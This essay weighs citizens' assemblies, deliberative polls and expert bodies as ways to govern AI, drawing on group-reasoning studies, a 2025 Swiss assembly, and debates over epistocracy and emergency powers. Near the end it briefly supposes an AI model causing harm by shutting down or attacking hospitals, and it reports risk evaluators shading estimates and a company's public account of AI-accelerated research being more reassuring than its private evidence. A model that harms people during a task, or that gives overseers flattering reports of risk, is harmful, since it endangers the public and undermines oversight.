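The public has been worse than experts at predicting AI progress, but most of the people who made those forecasts answered a survey alone, and discussion might have helped them. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge the reasons others give them. On this account, people are lazy and biased when they defend their own opinions, but much more demanding when they assess other people's arguments. Someone who thinks alone can therefore easily keep a bad answer that a group would reject.

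### Experiments on group reasoning

Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. They then showed each person one of their own explanations, attributed to someone else. Of the people who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument. They were also more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong.

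Groups can gain a lot from deliberation. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. They have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. In a 1998 experiment with 143 students, the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of those who worked alone got this right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

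Voting could not have produced this result. If five people each have a 9% chance of being right and vote independently, the majority is right about 0.6% of the time. One member solving the problem and convincing the rest would not fully explain the result either, since the chance that at least one of five or six people would solve it alone is only about 40%. Some groups apparently worked out an answer together that none of their members would have found alone.

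However, anyone can check the answer to the Wason task after hearing the explanation. Patrick Laughlin, who studied group decisions, found that on problems like this, one or two members with the right answer can usually convince the group. On questions of judgement, groups tend to adopt the view most of their members already held. Deciding whether a safety test for an AI model is strict enough is closer to a question of judgement.

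Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2022), in *Analytical Democratic Theory*, use this research to criticise both sides of the dispute about democracy. They argue that biased individuals can still reason well together, and that people conform less than sceptics of democracy think. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, some participants agreed with a group that gave obviously false answers, but hardly anyone did so when they could answer privately. This seems a good reason for assemblies to vote in secret. But Farrell and colleagues also think epistemic democrats often overestimate deliberation. Landemore claims that giving everyone equal power is the best overall method for solving common problems, and they say no research framework yet exists for testing that claim against its rivals.

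In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether some groups are generally more intelligent than others. They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single "collective intelligence factor" accounted for more than 40% of the variation in their scores. This factor was only weakly related to the intelligence of individual members. It was higher in groups whose members took more equal turns to speak and were better at reading emotions. If these findings are right, choosing the most able people for a panel may matter less than how the panel conducts its discussions.

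Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found almost the opposite in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, the members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and equal turn-taking made no difference. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and questioned whether there was a general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with data from 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, which depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. The factor probably exists, but its causes are still disputed, so it would be unwise to design an assembly around it.

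Payam Aminpour and colleagues came closer to a real policy problem in 2021. They asked recreational anglers, commercial fishers and fishery managers in Massachusetts to draw diagrams of what affects the striped bass population, and combined the diagrams mathematically. Judged against scientific opinion, combining diagrams from all three groups gave a better model than combining diagrams from one group. But the participants did not deliberate with each other, and a study that used this standard could hardly show that local people knew something the scientists did not. It supports consulting people with different experience of a problem, who may be a small part of the public.

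### The Swiss citizens' assembly

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a federal university of technology in Lausanne. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers sent letters to 7,000 randomly selected people aged 16 or over, and 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI. Of these, 177 said they were willing and able to attend. The organisers then held a lottery among the volunteers, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would resemble the population.

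| | Respondents | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4 to 7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than the other respondents. The lottery more than reversed the education gap and narrowed the political one, although in a group this small 8.1% is three people.

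A lottery like this can correct only for characteristics that the organisers take into account. They adjusted for age, sex, education and politics, but apparently not for opinions about AI, even though their questionnaire had asked about them. Nine in ten recipients did not reply to the letter. The organisers suspect that some ignored it because they felt they knew too little about AI, but an assembly is meant to represent these people too.

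The members spent much of the first weekend learning. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and what it takes to develop it. He spoke again on the second day, along with Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology policy group. Two members of parliament answered questions about regulation and digital sovereignty.

The members then proposed issues in small groups and voted to narrow them to eight clusters. On the third day they merged or dropped some of these, leaving five. Each issue went to one of five working groups, so about eight people wrote the first draft of each set of proposals. The whole assembly debated the drafts on the last day and voted where it had to choose between them. The EPFL AI Center does not give the vote counts, so it is unclear how many members supported each proposal.

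The members made 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, secure funding for research, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a task force against cybercrime. They asked for public education about AI and more money for sports clubs, theatres and scouts. For workers, they proposed retraining, changes to unemployment insurance, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted stronger copyright and a label for work made by humans.

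Specialists have recommended many of these measures for years, including national strategies, audits, retraining and education. A defender of expert rule could reasonably say that a few specialists would have quickly written most of the list themselves.

The proposals that specialists would be less likely to make mostly concern how people want to live. An expert on AI policy has little reason to think of scout groups, but the assembly's members worried that an "all-AI" world would leave people with less human company. They also wanted everyone to remain free not to use AI. Their proposal to label human work is less common than proposals to label AI output, and it doesn't require every AI developer to cooperate. But the assembly suggested proving human authorship with a tamper-proof digital signature, which can show that nobody has altered a file since it was signed, but not that the signer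 made it without AI. An engineer could easily have pointed this out, so a mixed group might have done better here than either citizens or specialists alone.

The assembly's omissions matter more for decisions about dangerous AI. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were that concerned about job losses. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and 21.3% of their choices went to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, compared with 9.1% to protecting workers. Yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to losing control of AI. In the preamble to its proposals, it asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions autonomously, but none of the proposals sets such a limit.

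The briefings may partly explain this. The EPFL AI Center lists data, energy, open models and data security among their topics, but not dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The members may also have thought that Switzerland could do little about those risks. Either way, their proposals don't show how much catastrophic risk these citizens would accept.

The assembly weakens the complaint that the public is too slow. Its members needed only two weekends, and the final report came out about three months later. Recruitment took additional weeks, but many expert committees take longer. However, the proposals are only advice, and a government that adopted them would still need time to turn them into law.

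### Polls with a control group

The Swiss assembly had no control group, so it is hard to say what the deliberation changed. The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, which deals with this problem. Organisers survey a representative sample, send its members a briefing, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A similar group answers both surveys without deliberating. If only the deliberators change their minds, news coverage between the surveys is unlikely to be the reason.

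The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's law governing algorithms that make predictions or decisions about people, in areas such as housing and health care. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively.

A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture,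 but preferred agents to ask about it rather than guess from their location or language.

The first finding mostly confirms what developers knew, since asking for approval before a risky step is already a standard safeguard. The second is more useful because an engineer might well assume that people would rather not answer questions about their culture, and the only good way to check is to ask them.

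Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for this forum, which is an improvement on relying mainly on the organiser's own professor. But six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the project. The guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants who thought companies should not release agents yet would have had trouble saying so in answer to those questions.

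Efforts to do this worldwide have gone slowly. In February 2025 the Stanford lab and Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs public consultations, launched a coalition to attempt it. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* says the first cycle aims to bring together more than 10,000 citizens from over 100 countries, and reports a trial with 70 students. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives* said the cycle would take place in 2025 and 2026. No results from it appear to be public yet.

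The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs Global Dialogues, which combine a survey with some interaction. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% of whom agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The organisation warns that participants are not representative of their countries' populations.

### The first company projects

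AI companies began experimenting with public input in 2022 and 2023. Meta held a forum where nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality, then held two more on generative AI. The first generative AI forum had 1,545 participants, and Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the second had around 900 in five countries. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of collecting public views, but Landemore, who advised that programme, says it led to nothing on the scale of OpenAI's reach.

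Anthropic's 2023 project is the most relevant to the quality of decisions because it allowed a direct comparison. About 1,000 Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI model to follow. Researchers trained one model on the resulting principles and another on principles the company had written, and the first was less biased in some areas. This is evidence that the public can improve on a company's own choices, but it is not evidence for deliberation, because the participants voted on each other's statements without discussing them.

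The project also had little effect on Anthropic's products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used one of the public's clauses to train a released model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which a small internal team had written with advice from outside experts but without a public consultation.

### Who writes the briefing

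Most people know little about AI when they join an assembly, so the people who brief them have a lot of influence. A survey at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of how much. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

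Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people moved depended on how familiar they were with the arguments:

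| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity had made no significant difference to people's estimates before the event, so the event seems to have created the gap between newcomers and experts. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

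The figures for experts mean very little, since there were only ten, all self-described, and just two changed their answers. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, their median estimate was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, so some people may have raised their answers because they thought the speaker wanted them to.

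It makes sense for newcomers to change their minds more than experts do, because more of what they hear is new to them. But they would change their minds whether the speaker was right or wrong. Members of an assembly are mostly newcomers, and an hour with one persuasive speaker could change their views a lot and leave them more confident.

The Swiss assembly seemed to move in the opposite direction, although someone can like AI more while also thinking it more likely to cause a catastrophe. By the end, its members had a significantly more favourable view of AI on average, in the statistical sense. They had heard mainly from a professor at a university centre for AI, and they recommended long-term funding for AI research, naming EPFL as a possible recipient. The briefing may have caused either result, but this does not prove it. Respondents trusted universities more than any other institution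 before the assembly began, which could also explain the funding recommendation.

The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests nobody pressured them. But people new to a subject can't easily tell what a briefing leaves out. A better safeguard would be to have speakers who disagree, and let each see the others' material in advance and say what is missing.

### Polarisation and the missing measure of success

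Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss subjects such as climate change in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, since people who already agree have little reason to criticise each other's arguments.

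Mixed groups can avoid the problem. In Meta's first forum on generative AI, people who had and had not used AI started with different views on questions such as whether chatbots may be offensive. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), both groups changed their minds and the gaps between them generally narrowed. This is another reason to consider people's opinions about AI when choosing an assembly's members, so that it includes people who disagree.

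But agreement does not prove accuracy, since a group can agree on a mistake, and some members of a divided group may be right. Ovadya and colleagues propose judging a democratic process by whether its participants are representative and well informed, whether they reason together, and whether the process can withstand manipulation, among other things. They warn that making a process binding is risky if it does not meet these requirements. The requirements are sensible, but a process could meet all of them and still produce bad advice.

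Control groups do not solve this either, because they show that deliberation changed people's opinions without showing that the new opinions are better. To find out, organisers could include factual questions that events will settle within a year, such as whether AI will reach a certain score on a test, and see whether deliberation makes the answers more accurate. They could also hold several assemblies with different speakers. EPFL had enough volunteers for four assemblies of 40. If all four had heard different speakers and made similar recommendations, it would be hard to attribute those recommendations to the briefing, though all four could still be wrong.

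### Landemore's plan

In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a worldwide consultation that would produce something useful even if there is very little time. It has three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.
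2. People from around the world discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a global assembly then confirms, changes or replaces the earlier text.

The final document would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate every day, but with greater consequences than if it did not exist. To show that companies can move quickly, she points out that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week.

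She concedes several problems with the first stage. Chatbot users may not be representative, the models' own values can be more extreme than those of people in any country, and it may be unclear how a model got from the answers to the draft. She thinks having several models debate the draft would help somewhat, although a few companies would still control them all.

In the first stage, people also tell a chatbot what they want without hearing other people's objections or criticising their arguments, which is what makes discussion valuable in the reasoning experiments. This would make it a poor way to find out how dangerous AI is, but it is less of a drawback for learning what people value or how AI has affected them, which are mostly the questions Landemore wants to ask.

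The companies' role is more worrying because they would ask the questions and summarise the answers for a document that might restrict them, and the later stages would start from their draft. They could reduce suspicion by publishing the answers, without names, so that others could write competing summaries.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) give a global assembly the more specific purpose of assuring companies and countries that if they slow AI development, their rivals will too. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player will defect if they expect others to. They argue that companies and countries would prefer a shared slowdown to a dangerous race, but only if they can trust their rivals to take part. Because they think evaluators hired by the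 companies cannot provide that assurance, they want a citizens' assembly that is independent of both companies and governments.

Rivals might well find such an assembly more impartial than each other's experts. But its members would need technical evaluators to tell them whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, and the rivals would then have to trust those evaluators.

### Lottery panels and the wider public

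Some democratic theorists object to relying on lottery panels at all. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a panel stops being representative in the relevant sense once its members learn things that other citizens have not. If everyone else has to accept the panel's conclusions without following its reasoning, they are deferring to a small group, much as they would under expert rule. A referendum after the assembly, as in Landemore's third stage, partly answers this objection, but only if voters have the time and interest to consider the assembly's reasons.

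Others think that temporary panels of individuals cannot do the work of parties, unions and campaign groups. These organisations represent people with opposing interests, who bargain repeatedly and remember earlier agreements. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how Americans argued over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. An early proposal gave great weight to the years of life each transplant would add, which favoured younger patients. Patients and doctors objected, and the system that eventually took effect gives less weight to those added years.

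Lasting groups may also be better at correcting mistakes. If the label for human-made work turns out to be easy to fake, artists' associations will probably notice and complain, whereas the 40-member Swiss assembly has disbanded. An assembly could hand its proposals to such groups, or meet again a year later to see what had happened to the proposals. But lasting groups can be very slow: the argument over the kidney algorithm took about ten years. They can also neglect people who have no organisation.

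## When to leave a decision to experts

Even an assembly that meets for only two weekends is too slow for some decisions about AI, such as what to do about a model that is already shutting down hospitals. Several philosophers argue that experts should have more power even when a decision isn't urgent.

### Voters with little reason to learn

Jason Brennan, a critic of democracy, argues in *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017) that typical voters support parties they would reject if they were well informed, and that this leads to bad government. Even defenders of democracy accept much of the evidence for this. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, reports that between 30% and 60% of people answer basic survey questions about politics incorrectly.

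The usual explanation for why voters know little about politics is that ignorance can be rational. Suppose a voter has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better party would be worth $1,000 to her. Finding out which party is better gains her a hundredth of a cent on average, which is hardly worth a minute's reading. Experts have more reason to learn about their subject because they are paid for their knowledge.

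Christiano replies that people vote largely for what they think is the common good. If the better party would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, the same one in 10 million chance is worth $10,000 to a voter who cares about all of them equally. He adds that people also know little about the food they eat and the machines they use, but manage well by relying on others. Wrong answers in a survey therefore don't prove that people vote badly. He thinks voting well depends on whether a society gives people good cues to follow. There is some reason to doubt that the cues about AI are good, because many of them come from companies that are selling it.

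In *Return of the Philosopher King?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians), Brennan says there is not yet enough evidence to definitely prefer epistocracy to democracy, because nobody has tried its most promising forms. He claims only that some feasible form would probably do better than democracy, and that we should adopt it if it does. In one form, an expert body can veto laws. In another, a lottery picks thousands of citizens before an election, and they can vote only if they first take part in exercises such as deliberating with each other.

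That lottery is very close to a citizens' assembly. Voter ignorance is a strong objection to a national vote on a technical question, but a much weaker one to a small group with briefings and time. A member of a 40-person assembly also has far more reason to pay attention than one voter among millions, because their vote has a real chance of affecting the result.

The version of expert rule most relevant to AI is narrower than any of Brennan's. In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey defends rule by institutions whose nonpolitical expertise becomes politically important. She argues that governments increasingly hand urgent, complicated problems to these institutions because the institutions do better than ordinary democratic decision-making.

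In *Expertise, policy-making and democracy*, Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022) point out that epidemiologists knew more than most people about how the coronavirus spread, but had no special knowledge of how to weigh deaths against economic damage or lost liberties. Governments clearly needed the epidemiologists, but expert bodies disagreed, so following the experts meant different policies in neighbouring countries. In the first phase of the pandemic, the Swedish authorities recommended much softer measures than their counterparts in Denmark, Finland and Norway. Critics also accused the British government's advisers of delaying a lockdown because they thought too much about what politicians and the public wanted.

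### Choosing aims and choosing means

Christiano proposes a division of labour that keeps most of the benefits of expertise. Citizens choose the aims of society and the trade-offs between them, in enough detail to guide policy, and the rest of the state finds the means. He gives citizens this role because a society has no uncontroversial way to identify experts on its aims, even if some people think about them better than others. For AI, citizens might decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for faster medical research, and specialists would design the tests and safeguards.

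Brennan compares this arrangement to a yacht whose owner chooses the destination and whose captain does the sailing. The owner can tell whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. But suppose voters elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles. The party may have failed, or it may have done as well as anyone could in terrible conditions. Voters would need to know social science to tell which, and this arrangement was supposed to spare them from having to learn it.

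The problem is worse for rare disasters. Suppose citizens set a limit of 1% on the risk of serious harm from each new AI model, and ten releases pass without an incident. The chance of this was about 90% if the specialists kept to the limit, and still about 60% if they secretly let the risk rise to 5%. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now be only 60% confident that the specialists obeyed.

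Christiano accepts part of this criticism. He calls his model incomplete because citizens are not really in control unless they have reasonable confidence that the state is pursuing the aims they chose. For AI, that confidence has to come from someone independent inspecting the specialists' work, not from waiting to see what happens.

Brennan also doubts that citizens are competent to choose aims. He says that he and Christiano have taught many students who could not grasp the most basic issues in political philosophy, even with their grades at stake. This is weak evidence, since a student who can't explain a theory of justice may still have a sensible view of how many jobs a medical breakthrough is worth. It is also no reason to prefer machine-learning engineers, most of whom have not studied political philosophy either.

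His better objection is that people can't choose aims sensibly without knowing the drawbacks. A 1% limit might delay new models by a week or by ten years, and a reasonable person could accept a week but not ten years. Citizens and specialists would therefore have to take turns. An assembly could propose a limit, hear what drawbacks specialists expect, and then confirm or change it. This takes longer than a single vote, but it need not delay any particular release if it happens beforehand.

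### Knowing more and being in charge

David Estlund thinks that arguments for expert rule often rely on the assumption that knowing what the law should be gives people the right to rule. In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on the debate site Cato Unbound, he called this inference the expert/boss fallacy and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else just by deciding whether Catholicism was true. Estlund's test for expert rule is whether a wide range of reasonable people, including people who are wrong about many other things, could accept the experts' claim to know better.

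Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund granted in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses can be legitimate. Thomas Mulligan has since argued that Estlund's objections would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government.

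This dispute is mostly about legitimacy, but Estlund also raises a concern about the quality of decisions. He argues that most political decisions are partly moral, and that whatever leads people to become educated may also give them traits that limit their moral judgment. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research. Estlund answered that we know to check for those because of past mistakes, and that there may be other such traits nobody has identified. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how large any bias is.

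Brennan agrees that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule. He relies instead on what he calls an anti-authority tenet, that we may keep ignorant or unreasonable people from holding power over others, just as we might protect someone from an incompetent surgeon. But if the public is excluded, somebody still has to decide whether to release an AI model, and the tenet does not show that the remaining people are competent. Applied consistently, it would also exclude many AI experts from decisions about risk, because many of those in Field's survey barely knew the main ideas in AI safety research.

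Christensen and colleagues describe a more practical answer to Estlund's question. An elected legislature can delegate a limited task to an expert body, as many countries do when they let a central bank set interest rates. The experts' authority then comes from the legislature, which can take it back, so it is important that the legislature can tell whether the experts are any good.

### How outsiders can recognise an expert

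In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide between two experts who disagree. He defines experts as people who have many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, or fewer false ones, and who can use what they know to answer new questions. A layperson mostly sees reputations, and a person can have the reputation of an expert without meeting this definition.

According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a layperson can try to choose between rival experts by assessing either the issue itself or the experts' reliability. The first approach is unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman takes the second and compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

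A layperson can ask whether an AI evaluator had access to the model and the company's data, or only to what the company published, much as they would ask whether a witness was at the scene. They can also ask whether the evaluator has a record of accurate judgements on similar questions, which corresponds to checking the witness's eyesight. Experts have such records on how well models resist known attacks and how quickly AI improves, but hardly any on catastrophes. Credentials are a poor substitute because, as Christensen and colleagues note, someone outside a field has trouble telling a good journal or institute from a mediocre one.

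A government that can't tell which experts are most reliable should expect less accuracy from expert rule. Suppose one panel of specialists would be right 90% of the time and another 60%. If officials can't tell which is which and pick one at random, the panel they appoint will be right 75% of the time on average. When comparing experts with the public, we should use the accuracy of the experts a government would actually appoint, which may be well below that of the best ones.

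### Biases that a council of experts would share

Brennan's most practical proposal is a council whose members must pass a demanding exam, with the public voting on what it covers. In *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, Vandamme (2019) assumes for the sake of argument that such a council would be better at finding means to an end. He thinks it would still make worse decisions overall, because good decisions must also be impartial, and efficient means to an unjust end have little value.

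He distinguishes deliberate misrule, such as council members serving themselves or giving in to lobbyists, from two kinds of honest mistake. Positional bias comes from lacking information about lives unlike one's own. A council of well-paid engineers could sincerely want to help clerks who lose their jobs to AI and still misjudge what losing a job is like. Implicit bias comes from stereotypes that affect people's judgement even when they reject them. An exam can't screen out either bias. It can test what candidates know about impartiality, but they can pretend to be impartial, and those who are impartial during the exam may behave differently once they have power. Requiring all members to pass the same exam may also make them more alike.

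Vandamme argues that elections reduce these biases because politicians who want votes have to listen to people the council could ignore. He admits that elections do this imperfectly and that such arguments can't prove much without evidence. Inclusion also doesn't help against a prejudice that most voters share. Robodebt is a difficult case for his argument, since an elected government ignored complaints about it for years. Still, he identifies a real weakness of expert councils, which more expertise doesn't fix and which a council may be too confident in its own knowledge to notice.

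The risk depends on how much power the experts have. Vandamme would welcome a council that only wrote reports and recommendations, but he warns against one that can veto any law it thinks unwise. He distinguishes such a council from a constitutional court, which has to justify its rulings by reference to rights that others have laid down. An expert body on AI is more like a court if it only decides whether a model meets a published limit, and more like the veto council if it also chooses the limit.

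### What waiting costs

These arguments suggest that involving more people often improves a decision, but the improvement may come too late. Whether to wait depends on how much better the later decision would be and how much harm the delay would do.

Suppose experts could decide now and be right 80% of the time, while a wider process would take three months and be right 90% of the time. A wrong decision costs 100 units. Deciding now has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10, plus whatever the delay costs. Waiting is therefore better only if three months of delay cost less than 10, or about 3.3 a month. In general, if the experts are right with probability *p* and the wider process with probability *q*, an error costs *L*, and the wider process takes *T* months, waiting pays when each month of delay costs less than

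$$\frac{(q-p)\,L}{T}$$

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real decision about AI. The accuracy of the wider process is the hardest to know. If that process were right 84% of the time instead of 90%, waiting would be worthwhile only if the loss from delay were less than about 1.3 a month. If it were no more accurate than the experts, there would be no reason to wait for the sake of quality.

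In this calculation, doubling the harm from an error doubles the delay worth accepting, so high stakes do not automatically favour a quick decision. The argument for urgency holds only if the harm from delay is also high, and that depends on what happens in the meantime. Delaying the release of a new model means going without its benefits for a while, whereas delaying the shutdown of a model that is attacking hospitals lets the attacks continue. People who call for a quick decision should have to say which kind of delay they mean and who would suffer from it. A company that loses sales while its model is unreleased has a reason to overestimate the harm to everyone else.

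Letting experts act now and reconsidering later can be better than either leaving the decision to them or waiting for the wider process. Suppose a wrong decision does 4 units of harm a month for 25 months, again 100 in total. The experts decide immediately, and the wider process replaces their decision three months later if it disagrees. If the experts have a 0.2 chance of being wrong, the expected harm from their mistakes in those three months is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. After that, the result is the same as if everyone had waited. Waiting from the start is then better only if the delay does less than 0.8 units of harm a month.

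This works only if someone can reverse the decision. A company can stop offering a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. If a mistake does all its harm at once, a later review can't prevent any of it, and the limit returns to 3.3 a month. Therefore, when experts must decide quickly, they should lean towards the option that is easier to undo. This usually means pausing a release, though pausing a model that hospitals rely on could do lasting harm too.

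### Limits agreed in advance and review afterwards

Most of the delay disappears if people settle questions of values before a decision is needed. A company that releases a model every two months can't hold a three-month consultation on each one, but a single consultation could set a risk limit for all of them. Specialists would then only have to judge whether each model was within the limit. Suppose that check took three days, or a tenth of a month, and the decisions were still right 90% of the time. By the same formula, the check would be worth doing unless delay cost more than 100 a month. In practice, accuracy would probably be somewhat lower, because nobody can foresee every case.

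A forum post from August 2026 about what an AI citizens' assembly should decide separates four tasks that people often lump together:

1. Stating what society values and how much risk it will bear.
2. Working out what has gone wrong in a technical incident.
3. Choosing an emergency response.
4. Judging afterwards whether the institutions involved acted properly.

The post assigns the first and last tasks to assemblies, which can take their time. Specialists handle diagnosis, which requires rare knowledge and quick work and involves details that could be dangerous to share with an assembly. In an emergency, officials respond within limits that an assembly has helped to set.

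For example, a legislature, advised by an assembly, could authorise a named official to suspend any AI model for 14 days if specialists put the chance that it is causing serious harm at 10% or more. If several hospitals lost access to their records one night, and by morning the specialists estimated a 30% chance that a certain model was responsible, the official could suspend it. The suspension would end after 14 days unless a court extended it, and a few months later an assembly would examine what the official did. The public would have no say that night, but it would have helped decide what the official may do, and the official couldn't make the emergency power permanent.

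It makes sense for the legislature to adopt the limits, even if an assembly proposes them. This partly answers Lafont's objection to lottery panels, because people who aren't on the panel can argue about the limits and vote out the legislators who adopted them.

Limits can fail in situations nobody anticipated, such as a harm that doesn't fit any category in the law. Officials need some discretion in these cases, but they should have to explain quickly why the existing rules did not apply. Reviewers can also be unfair in hindsight. The official may have been right to suspend the model on a 30% estimate even if it turns out to have been harmless. The specialists should therefore record their estimates and reasons at the time, so that reviewers judge the decision by what people knew then.

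Less obviously, the people who make the estimates can shade them to stay within a limit. If a company must stop at 1%, its evaluators can let it continue by reporting 0.9% instead of 1.1%. Limits and reviews are useful only if outsiders can check these numbers, and secrecy can prevent that.

### Secrecy is a separate problem from speed

Governments and companies often have to keep some test results secret. A report explaining how an AI model had helped with a particular step in making a virus would be a useful guide for terrorists. It would be just as dangerous a year later, so giving the public more time would not make it safe to publish. The need for secrecy and the need for speed require separate arguments, because a decision can be quick and public, or slow and secret.

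Confidentiality can protect the public from dangerous information, but companies can also use it to keep information from competitors, and officials to avoid embarrassment. An outsider who sees a blacked-out paragraph can't tell why it was redacted. One partial solution is to let a trusted outsider see everything and report on it, as Anthropic did with the evaluator METR in 2026.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, which put them "at the scene" in Goldman's terms. They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data, and took no payment.

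The public can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is certainly a commercial reason, and it could also be a safety reason if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous.

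The missing evidence matters because the estimated speed-up depends on how one analyses the data. On one index of ability, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4 times. Other researchers could debate which choices were best if they had the full data, but at present they largely have to rely on METR's judgment.

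The assessment also showed why access is valuable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published in August with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement left readers with a more reassuring impression than the evidence justified, though it was not clearly false.

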